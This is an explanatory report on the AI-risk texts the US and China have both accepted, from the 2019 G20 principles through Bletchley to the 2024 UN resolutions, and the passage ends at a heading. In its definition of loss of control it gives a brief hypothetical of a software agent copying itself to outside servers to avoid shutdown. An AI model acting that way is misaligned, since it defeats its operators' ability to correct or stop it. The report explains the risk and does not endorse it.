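# Where the United States and China Have Officially Agreed on AI Risk

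## What it means for two governments to agree on AI risk

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each regards the other as its chief rival in the field. Their officials describe the dangers of AI differently, but since 2019 the two governments have accepted several of the same statements about those dangers. Both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, an international warning about the most capable AI models, and in Lima in 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. How much these statements matter depends partly on how each government accepted them, which can range from not objecting at a large international meeting to ratifying a text as law.

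Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users and nobody can correct it in time. For example, a software agent might copy itself to outside servers when its operators try to shut it down. Human control is the principle that a person, not an AI system, makes a given decision, above all the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two governments can agree to keep a person in charge of a missile launch without agreeing on anything about loss of control.

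### The two official framings

American officials stress national security, innovation and opposition to global regulation. President Donald Trump made this case to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), he called AI "almost completely good" but said it has "some bad elements" that need careful management. He also said the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for all AI since September 2026.

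News outlets disagree about one word of that speech. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, also has "robust". But Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) and Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), which cites CBS News, have "globalist". Opposing "robust" regulation would mean opposing strict rules from any source, including the United States, whereas "globalist" would limit the objection to rules from international bodies. In either version, Trump opposes a strong international regulator.

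American diplomats had already taken that position at the United Nations. According to a UN meeting summary, the American delegate in February 2026 called the organization's new scientific panel on AI a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate asked the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

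US opposition to regulation does not extend to export controls. Business Standard reports that days before Trump's speech, the US Commerce Department issued a licensing rule for data center operators in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The rule is meant to restrict China's access to offshore computing power that runs on American-designed chips.

Chinese officials stress development, equal access and a central role for the UN. On 16 November 2026, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. According to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, a China News Service report (曾, 2026), Mao called AI the common wealth of all humanity and rejected ideological dividing lines and closed, exclusive "small circles". Mao said all sides should work together on the development and governance of AI.

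Mao did not mention the UN that day, but another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, had done so on 28 September. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that Guo stressed the UN's central role in a fair system of global AI governance and, in the same answer, offered to continue government talks on AI with the United States. In Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026), Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, makes the demand for equal access more sharply, warning against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolize AI resources.

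Each framing suits the government that uses it. The United States has the best chips and little reason to let an assembly in which every state has one vote write the rules, while China is subject to export controls and has good reason to ask for open access. They mostly disagree about who should write the rules and who should get the technology. In the remarks that reporters quoted, Trump did not say what the "bad elements" are, Mao named no dangers, and neither mentioned frontier AI or loss of control. Both governments could therefore accept a general sentence about the dangers of AI without giving up their main positions, provided that it leaves open who writes the rules.

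### Kinds of agreement, from weakest to strongest

| Kind of agreement | What each government does | What it remains free to do |
|---|---|---|
| Similar unilateral statements | Makes much the same point on its own | Reword or drop the point at any time |
| The same vote | Votes the same way on a UN resolution | Vote differently next year, or have quite different reasons |
| Adoption by consensus | Lets a resolution pass without asking for a vote | Put reservations on record |
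| Co-sponsorship | Adds its name to a draft resolution before adoption | Leave the recommendations undone |
| Joint endorsement | Puts its name to the same international text | Read general wording in its own way |
| Matching readouts | Publishes its own account of a meeting, with the same point in it | Add claims that the other side leaves out |
| Joint statement | Negotiates and issues a single text with the other | Depart from it without legal penalty |
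| Binding treaty | Signs and ratifies a text that creates legal duties | Attach reservations or withdraw, where the treaty allows it |

Similar unilateral statements hardly count as agreements. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution, according to Anadolu, and President Xi Jinping called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth", according to IANS. Both leaders praised AI on the same day, but neither took on any obligation to the other by doing so.

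Governments use votes, consensus and co-sponsorship mainly in the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit. The UN's guide to its decision-making describes the Assembly's resolutions as recommendations without legal force. In a handbook for delegates, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs gives one exception, for decisions on what members must pay into the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets. A vote for a resolution on AI therefore shows other governments a state's position at the time but does not bind the state to it. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

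Consensus means less at the UN than in ordinary speech. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, define it as the absence of any formal objection, and a request for a vote counts as an objection. A state that joins a consensus may still dislike parts of the text. Negotiations often end in a "silence procedure", in which delegations send the tentative text to their capitals and treat it as agreed if no government objects by a deadline.

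Consensus is stronger evidence of agreement in some forums than in others. According to the UN guide, the General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, so a government that joins one has often only chosen not to object. Votes are more common in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Ebo and Prizeman count 49 votes among the 63 proposals it adopted at its 2025 session, so consensus there suggests broader agreement.

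Consensus can be ranked above a yes vote as a sign of agreement, even though a delegate must act to vote yes and can join a consensus by staying silent. One argument for this ranking is that any single state could have broken the consensus and chose not to. Another is based on "agreed language", meaning phrases from earlier resolutions that negotiators reuse when they cannot settle on new ones. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs notes that such phrases carry more weight if they come from a consensus text than from one that went to a vote.

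Even so, a consensus can end quickly. The Assembly created the scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Less than six months later, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed.

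Co-sponsoring a draft is a deliberate act. A state must add its name, and if it does so after the sponsors have submitted the text, a UN official reads the name aloud before adoption. Co-sponsors also give up the right to explain their vote afterwards, which is how states usually qualify their support. A missing name is harder to interpret, because states cannot co-sponsor some drafts, such as those submitted by the president of the Assembly.

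The remaining kinds of agreement do not need the UN. In a joint endorsement, such as the Bletchley Declaration, both governments endorse the same text along with many other governments, and the two may never have negotiated its wording with each other. Matching readouts are the separate accounts that the two governments publish after meeting each other. Each government decides what to tell its own public, so a point that appears in both accounts is one that both were willing to acknowledge. In a joint statement, the two governments issue a single account. All of these texts are non-binding, meaning they create no legal duty and carry no penalty.

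A treaty creates legal duties only for states that join it. Ebo and Prizeman point out that a state can join the consensus on a treaty's wording and later attach a reservation or decide not to join the treaty.

### How a government narrows a text it has accepted

In an explanation of position, a state says how it reads a text it has accepted, or why it voted as it did. Delegates may deliver one before or after the Assembly acts. The state may offer an interpretation or regret an omission. It may also go further and dissociate itself from particular paragraphs, declaring that it does not consider itself bound by them, while the full text still passes by consensus.

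Both governments have recorded objections in a UN working group on digital security that still adopted its reports by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman reproduce an example from each. In July 2023 China and ten other states complained about wording on human rights, humanitarian law and gender, and reserved the right "to interpret or reject" anything that contradicted their national laws and values. In July 2025 the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of the group's final report over references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

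The two governments sometimes join a consensus on a text that each faults for different reasons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a review of twenty years of UN work on the information society, including passages on AI. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) reports that the United States did not call a vote but opposed the references to the scientific panel on AI and to the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework for digital cooperation. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that the text did not mention "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that richer states have greater obligations. The United States thought the text went too far on international governance, while the bloc thought it offered too little help to poorer countries.

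How much a reservation weakens an agreement depends on what it objects to. The United States' 2025 *Explanation of vote* in the First Committee lists 16 draft resolutions, and its objections concern wording on gender, the development goals and the Pact for the Future, a UN declaration of 2024. A blanket objection like this may leave a sentence about AI risk untouched, but an objection to the AI panel itself does not. Ebo and Prizeman observe that, in the longer term, negotiators are also less likely to treat wording as agreed language once a state has dissociated itself from the outcome.

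### Four tests of depth

The rank of a text reveals little about its content. A treaty can be vague, and a pair of readouts can contain a precise promise. Four tests deal with the content:

1. Do both sides confirm the same words?
2. Does either government have to carry out a specific act?
3. Does the agreement create a body, a channel or a date?
4. Can outsiders see whether the governments comply?

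In a hypothetical example, an American readout includes the sentence "The two leaders agreed that humans should keep control of advanced AI." This claim passes the first test if the Chinese readout includes the same sentence. It fails if the Chinese readout contains only "AI should serve humanity", because a government could believe that and still let machines make a great many decisions.

Even with identical wording, the sentence fails the second test, because it doesn't require officials in either capital to do anything differently, and nobody has settled which systems are "advanced" or which decisions count. If the leaders add that each government will require an officer's approval before an AI system launches a cyberattack, the text names a specific act and passes the second test. If they also add that officials will meet by 1 March to compare their rules, it passes the third.

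The fourth is the hardest because military orders are secret, so neither journalists nor the other government could tell whether officers approve each attack. Publishing the two orders would help only in part, since outsiders would know that the rule exists but not whether anyone follows it.

A text can fail one test and still pass the next. For example, two governments may set a date for talks without promising to change any policy. They have still created something, and anyone can check whether the talks take place.

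## The first shared texts, 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and 2023 the United States and China accepted four international texts about the risks of AI. Two are sets of principles from 2019, one on AI in general and the other on autonomous weapons. The third is a call to action on military AI from February 2023, and the fourth is the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI from November 2023. Many other governments also accepted each text, and none of the four is legally binding. The first three deal mostly with fairness, accountability and the laws of war. At Bletchley the two governments also warned that the most capable models could cause a catastrophe.

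### Two sets of principles in 2019

The first shared text originated in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies and include the United States but not China. The OECD adopted principles on AI on 22 May 2019. The trade and digital economy ministers of the G20, a forum of major economies, endorsed them on 9 June, according to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). All G20 members, including China and the United States, took part in the ministers' meeting in Tsukuba, Japan (G20, 2019). The ministers recommended the subject to their leaders, who met in Osaka later that month.

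The five G20 AI Principles concern inclusive growth, human-centered values, transparency, safety and accountability. On safety, the ministers agreed that AI systems should function properly even under misuse or "other adverse conditions" and should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". They listed concerns about the labor market, privacy, security, ethics and unequal access to technology. They did not discuss loss of control, although they asked for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". China also accepted a sentence asking those who build and run AI systems to respect human rights and "democratic values", a phrase that Beijing and Washington interpret very differently.

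The ministers wrote that the G20 "supports" the OECD text's five principles, which apply to anyone who develops or operates AI, but only "takes note of" the second half, which lists what governments should do. Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies* reproduces a later statement in which the G20's digital ministers supported both halves. Each government committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", so it remained free to decide what the principles required.

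The second text of 2019 concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty restricting especially harmful or indiscriminate arms. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a group of government experts drew up ten "possible" guiding principles in 2018. In August 2019 the group dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle.

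The treaty's members endorsed all eleven principles by consensus that November, according to the Arms Control Association. Neither the United States nor China blocked the consensus. Delegates from both countries had spoken in August when the expert group debated its report, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019).

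Under the principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Designers should assess risks at every stage, and states should consider the danger that hackers or terrorists could get hold of the weapons. The eleventh principle is that "human–machine interaction" should be good enough to keep a weapon's use lawful, though its form can vary with the weapon and the circumstances. The experts could not agree on how much control a person must have.

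Most delegations wanted to write about "human control", while the United States preferred "human judgment", the term in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the American delegation's insistence. France, Russia and Britain also objected to the phrase, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, an account of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The United States' later agreement with China on human control covers only nuclear weapons, so it applies to far fewer decisions than a rule covering every use of an autonomous weapon would.

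The experts adopted the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The principles became the basis of the group's work in 2020, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The agreed wording was still provisional in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft of 18 December, and the group had not yet decided what kind of instrument it was drafting.

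### UNESCO's recommendation, a doubtful case

The United States was not a member of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, when the agency's members adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021. Some lists of shared US–China commitments nevertheless include it. All 193 member states, including China, adopted the text unanimously, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The United States rejoined in July 2023 after a five-year absence, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023) reported.

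Digital Policy Alert's *UNESCO recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of technology rules, lists the United States among the countries covered, probably because it uses UNESCO's membership after the United States rejoined. According to CGTN, Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, argued that the United States should rejoin because its absence was letting China write the rules on AI. His argument is evidence that Washington wanted a say in UNESCO's future work on AI, but not that it accepted what the members had written without it. This report therefore does not count the recommendation as a joint endorsement.

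China's acceptance may not mean much either. The recommendation is voluntary. Under it, states should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) points out that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for such surveillance.

### The Hague call to action, February 2023

The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 57 endorsers of the summit's call to action, including China and the United States. Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not join, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*.

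The REAIM call to action (2023) acknowledges that its endorsers "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" the effects of military AI. It lists worldwide concerns about unreliable systems, unclear liability and unintended escalation. It also notes that a military that adopts AI too slowly may be at a disadvantage, while one that adopts it without enough testing may cause harm by accident. The United States and China face this dilemma with each other, though the call does not mention any particular rivalry.

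The endorsers come closest to a commitment when they promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when using military AI. Accountability is a weaker requirement than human control, because an army could hold a commander accountable for an air strike even if software had chosen the target and no person had reviewed the choice. Elsewhere the endorsers mostly invite states to take steps such as training people, sharing lessons and writing national frameworks.

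A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, describes the call as "modest". It cites human rights experts and academics who objected that the call was not legally binding and failed to deal with AI-guided drones. The call did not settle where any rules would come from. At the same summit, the United States put forward its own framework for military AI, while China recommended working through the UN.

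The summit also left the meaning of "military AI" open. In the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), the hosts announced a Global Commission, partly to clarify how to define AI in the military domain. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), the text from the 2026 summit, lists neither the United States nor China as an endorser.

### Why Britain invited China to Bletchley

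Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On 17 October, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Chinese foreign ministry accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy.

Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reports that Liz Truss, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's predecessor, attacked the decision to invite China. Sunak replied in a speech the week before the summit that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Jeffrey Ding, a George Washington University professor who studies China's technology, told Henshall that a discussion of frontier models needs both China and the United States because they are two of the main developers.

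Britain did not invite China to every session. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions among "like-minded countries", according to Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023). The newspaper also mentions earlier reports that Britain had considered excluding Chinese delegates from half of the sessions for fear of spying. Dividing the program probably made the invitation easier to defend, because Sunak could get China to endorse a general text without admitting its officials to talks about security testing.

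At the opening session, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, shared the stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology. Raimondo's department had just issued the chip restrictions.

The organizers published the Declaration at the opening, according to *首个全球性AI声明*, a report on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times. Negotiators must therefore have settled the wording beforehand. The official text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has no signatures, although news reports usually say that governments "signed" it. It ends by listing the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, as "countries represented". New Zealand joined in October 2024.

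### What the governments warned about

Much of the Declaration covers familiar ground, such as privacy, bias, transparency and the benefits of AI for health and education. The new material is in a paragraph on the "frontier", where the governments say that particular safety risks arise. They describe two sources of danger:

- **Misuse.** A person may deliberately use a capable model to do harm.
- **Loss of control.** The governments refer to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is researchers' term for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users want.

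The governments attribute these problems partly to ignorance. Nobody fully understands what frontier models are capable of, which makes their behavior hard to predict.

The Bletchley Declaration says its signatories are "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that frontier systems may amplify other risks, such as disinformation. It gives no examples of the cybersecurity or biotechnology risks. Common worries are that a model could help attackers break into a power grid or a hospital network, or help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

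In the Declaration's strongest sentence, the governments see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of these models. Deliberate harm corresponds to misuse and unintentional harm includes loss of control, so both governments accepted that misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic. They did not say how likely that is. Some news reports made the warning sound stronger. The Global Times wrote of a catastrophic risk "to humanity", and Huanqiu of fears for human survival, but the Declaration does not mention human extinction or any threat to humanity as a whole.

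The governments then set an agenda of identifying shared risks, building a scientific understanding of them, and developing policies in each country to match the risks. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They said that companies developing frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

Some of the wording suits each country's official position, described earlier. American officials could point to a passage favoring "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, and Chinese officials to passages about the digital divide and help for developing countries. The governments also agreed to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", which allowed China to keep preferring the UN while the United States preferred smaller groups.

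### Definitions, thresholds and duties missing from the text

The Declaration defines frontier AI only loosely, as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", along with some specialized systems that could cause harm. The governments did not specify whether "today" means November 2023 or moves forward with the technology. Under the first reading, the definition now covers many ordinary products, while under the second, a model can stop being a frontier model simply because a competitor releases a better one.

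The Bletchley Declaration does not define catastrophic harm, which could mean a hundred deaths, a million, or economic damage with no deaths. It also sets no threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a result on a safety test, above which a developer must notify a government or stop. Two governments could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the Declaration applies to a particular model.

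The text creates no duties that a government could clearly break. The governments "resolve", "encourage" and "recognise". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times, including in the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. The governments twice allow for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The Declaration does not cover military uses, export controls or whether developers should release their models openly, a question that divided the two delegates on the day.

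### What Raimondo and Wu said

Raimondo described frontier risks in much the same terms as the Declaration. Her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023), attributed the unique dangers of the most advanced AI to misuse and to the risk that systems "may not operate as we intend". She recalled that the superpowers of the nuclear age had cooperated despite their rivalry. She also announced a US AI Safety Institute, which would develop standards and test models, and a partnership with its new British counterpart.

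Wu also called for safety testing. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him as saying that countries should set up "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The delegates were close on these two points, and Wu's statement about control is broader than anything in the Declaration. But he did not explain what control would require, and Raimondo did not use his phrase.

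They disagreed over who should have the technology. Raimondo wanted every country to ensure that dangerous AI does not "fall into the wrong hands". Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters that Wu said all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and called for making the technology publicly available on open-source terms. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that the remark about rights alluded to the American chip restrictions. Open-source release would make it harder to keep a dangerous model away from anyone, because a developer cannot recall a model that users have downloaded.

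Wu was repeating Chinese policy. President Xi Jinping had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, the day after the new American restrictions. Its Chinese text includes the principle of equal rights and calls for making AI more controllable and preventing terrorists from misusing it. The official English version, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), also acknowledges "unpredictable risks". China had therefore already accepted several of the concerns raised at Bletchley in its own document, but without the summit's emphasis on frontier models or catastrophe.

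Chinese officials gave the initiative more publicity than the Declaration. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the state news agency's report on the first day, covers the delegation's promotion of the initiative and its demand for a larger role for developing countries, but does not mention the Declaration. Ten days later, the Chinese ambassador in London promoted the initiative in an article for The Times, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023). Raimondo's prepared remarks do not mention the Declaration either.

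### The testing statement that China did not join

On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments should test frontier models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the British chair, lists the European Union and ten countries, including the United States. Ten companies also took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Neither China nor any Chinese company took part. The group also left out 17 other countries that had endorsed the Declaration, including India and Brazil.

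This statement is more specific than the Declaration. The participants recognized a growing role for governments in ensuring that outside evaluators test frontier models, before and after release, for capabilities that threaten national security or public safety. Governments planned to invest in their own testing staff, share results where it was safe, and work toward common methods. These plans carried no penalties, but they were concrete enough for officials to start on.

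Testing of this kind can reveal what a model might do in a cyberattack and where its safeguards fail. Governments have reason to withhold such results from a rival, and the participants spoke of working with governments that had "aligned interests". In the Global Times, Qin An of the China Society of Police Law complained that Western countries were forming a "small circle" against China. Whatever the motive, the arrangement separated the warning, which China helped to issue on the first day, from the testing, which the United States planned with its partners on the second.

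### How much Bletchley mattered

Sunak welcomed the Declaration as a landmark agreement among the greatest AI powers on the urgency of understanding the risks, according to the Institute of Export & International Trade. Some commentators overstated how new it was. In *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, Sim describes it as the first international agreement that both China and the United States had signed since 2018. Yet both had endorsed the REAIM call nine months earlier and accepted the two sets of principles in 2019.

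The Bletchley Declaration was the first text endorsed by both governments that warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI and mentioned loss of control as a possible cause. This was a larger step for China than it may seem, because people there voiced concerns about advanced AI less often than people in the West, Drexel told Henshall. A few days before the summit, several Chinese academics, including the eminent computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-authored a paper calling for tighter regulation, and Drexel suspected that officials had approved the paper. After the summit, officials from either country who wanted to raise the subject could cite a text that both governments had endorsed.

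Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, thought more cooperation was possible. He told Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, when relations between them were bad. That agreement shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow shared interest, but its relevance to Bletchley is limited because it was a binding treaty.

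The opposite view is that the Declaration required neither government to give anything up. The United States kept its chip restrictions, and China did not have to change any of its rules. President Biden had issued the executive order behind Raimondo's new institute earlier that week, so it cannot have been a result of the summit. Drexel said that anyone who saw the two countries coming together at Bletchley would "miss the forest for the trees", given that Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on China. He also suggested that taking part in safety talks might give Beijing more time to develop its own AI.

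The skeptics are right that the texts imposed no obligations, but their case against the value of the wording is weaker. Both governments could have called for international cooperation on AI without mentioning catastrophe or control, as they had in the G20 principles. By endorsing stronger wording, each took a public position that the other could later quote.

### The four tests applied

| Text | Same words? | Specific act? | Body, channel or date? | Visible compliance? |
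|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | Yes | Partly: legal review of new weapons, under existing law | No new body | No |
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | Yes | No, only invitations | Not in the call itself | Only where states publish their frameworks |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | Partly: another meeting in 2024 | Only attendance at the meeting |

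All four texts pass the first test because governments accepted a single document each time. Chinese press coverage provides some further confirmation for Bletchley. The Global Times reported in English, and Huanqiu in Chinese, that China had joined a warning about catastrophic risk.

Only the weapons principles come close to passing the second test, because they require a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal. That requirement applies "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", so it adds little to what states already had to do. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, Austria said during the talks that such reviews are national procedures at each state's discretion.

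In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024 but set no date. Their research network had no members, budget or secretariat. The declaration created no line of communication between Washington and Beijing, though Biden and Xi discussed AI when they met in California two weeks later.

Compliance with the Declaration is nearly impossible to judge from outside, except for whether American and Chinese delegates came to the next summit. The governments had not agreed to report on their policies, and a government that did nothing could say it had found no action "appropriate".

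## The UN resolutions of 2024 that both governments backed

In 2024 the United States and China each brought a resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly, and each co-sponsored the other's. The American text, resolution 78/265, concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Chinese text, resolution 78/311, concerns capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries gain the skills, equipment and institutions they need to develop and use AI. The Assembly's 193 members adopted both by consensus, so they have far wider backing than the Bletchley Declaration. However, their warnings are milder, and neither resolution mentions catastrophic harm, frontier AI or loss of control.

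### Dates and sponsors

On 21 March, the UN General Assembly adopted the American text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote. On 1 July, it adopted the Chinese text, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), in the same way.

The UN General Assembly lists 123 states as sponsors of the American draft, including the United States. Fifty-five sponsored it from the start, and 68, including China, joined later. Some news reports count one more, such as *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* (Lederer, 2024), which gives 123 co-sponsors in addition to the United States. The General Assembly lists more than 140 states as sponsors of the Chinese draft. China and 27 others sponsored it from the start, and the United States joined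 later.

Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, spoke for the backers of the American resolution a week before its adoption, and China was not among them, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Media Stakeout by Linda Thomas-Greenfield* (2024). Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reports that China joined "at the last minute".

The two lists of sponsors show that governments did not sign automatically, even though a late signature carries little risk and lets the new sponsor share the credit for a text that is almost sure to pass. Russia and Cuba co-sponsored the Chinese text but not the American one, while India did the reverse. Washington and Beijing could each have joined the consensus on the other's text without co-sponsoring it.

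As co-sponsors, both governments gave up the right to explain their votes afterwards. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, a press account of the March meeting, reports only one speech on the AI text, the American one introducing it. Each government's statements to the press and speeches for its own draft are therefore the best evidence of how it interpreted the two texts.

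### The negotiations

Sullivan (2024) wrote in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the American text took "nearly four months and countless hours" to negotiate. Besheer (2024) reported in *At UN, Nations Cooperate Toward Safe, Trustworthy AI Systems* that the Biden administration consulted more than 120 countries and incorporated feedback from many of them, including China.

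*United Nations Adopts US-Led Resolution to Safely Develop AI* cites an anonymous senior American official who described "lots of heated conversations" with rivals, including Russia and China, in more than 40 hours of sessions. The official also said of Russia, China and Cuba, "We did generally include most of their suggested edits."

The official had reason to present the United States as a good listener, and the report does not identify the edits. The final text has long passages on funding and technology for poorer countries, which fit China's position, but most Assembly members wanted them too. In Khaleej Times' *UN adopts first global artificial intelligence resolution*, an American official defends the "balance" between furthering development and protecting human rights, which is another clue to what the negotiators argued about.

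After the March adoption, China announced its own resolution. Tao Wang, a spokeswoman for the Chinese mission, said AI "has not fully benefited the vast majority of developing countries" and that the new resolution would complement other countries' initiatives (Business Standard, *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*). Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reports that China held four rounds of consultations with member states, along with bilateral talks.

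Less is known about what the United States asked for in those talks. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the process.

### The two texts compared

| Subject | American text, March 2024 | Chinese text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Misuse and missing safeguards "pose risks", with a long list of harms | The same causes "could pose potential risks and challenges", with no list |
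| Human rights | States should "refrain from or cease" using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | States must respect human rights, with no call to stop using any system |
| Development | Trustworthy AI can speed up progress toward the UN's development goals | States should enjoy "equal opportunities" to develop and use AI |
| Digital divide | Aid with infrastructure, funding and skills | Similar aid, plus voluntary joint laboratories and training centers |
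| Standards | "Internationally interoperable" safeguards and standards | No provision on technical standards |
| Discrimination between countries | Recognizes a need to work together toward a "non-discriminatory business environment" | "Calls upon the international community" to provide one |
| Role of the UN | "Uniquely contributes" to global consensus on AI | "Important role" in building AI capacity |

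China's drafters evidently worked from the American text. They cited it and repeated several of its phrases, including its list of the stages of an AI system's life, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". In the first numbered paragraph of each resolution, the Assembly resolves to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". Agreed language spreads at the UN through such repetition. China could be fairly confident that Washington would accept phrases it had itself proposed or approved three months earlier.

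Both texts also trace the risks to the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI systems, for example "without adequate safeguards". The American text then lists possible harms, such as discrimination, damage to the integrity of information, invasions of privacy, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". The Chinese text is doubly hedged and mentions only "potential risks and challenges" that AI "could" pose.

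The American text also encourages states to reduce risk by promoting testing before release, ways for users and outsiders to report flaws and incidents, and labels on AI-generated content where feasible. China had not joined the Bletchley statement on testing frontier models, so its backing of this text was a modest step toward a shared view that developers should test their systems before release. The text does not, however, assign that testing to governments or ask them to exchange results.

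"Human oversight" appears once in the American text, in a passage on decisions that affect users. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, for instance, a person might review the refusal. Oversight of this kind is much narrower than preventing loss of control.

#### Human rights

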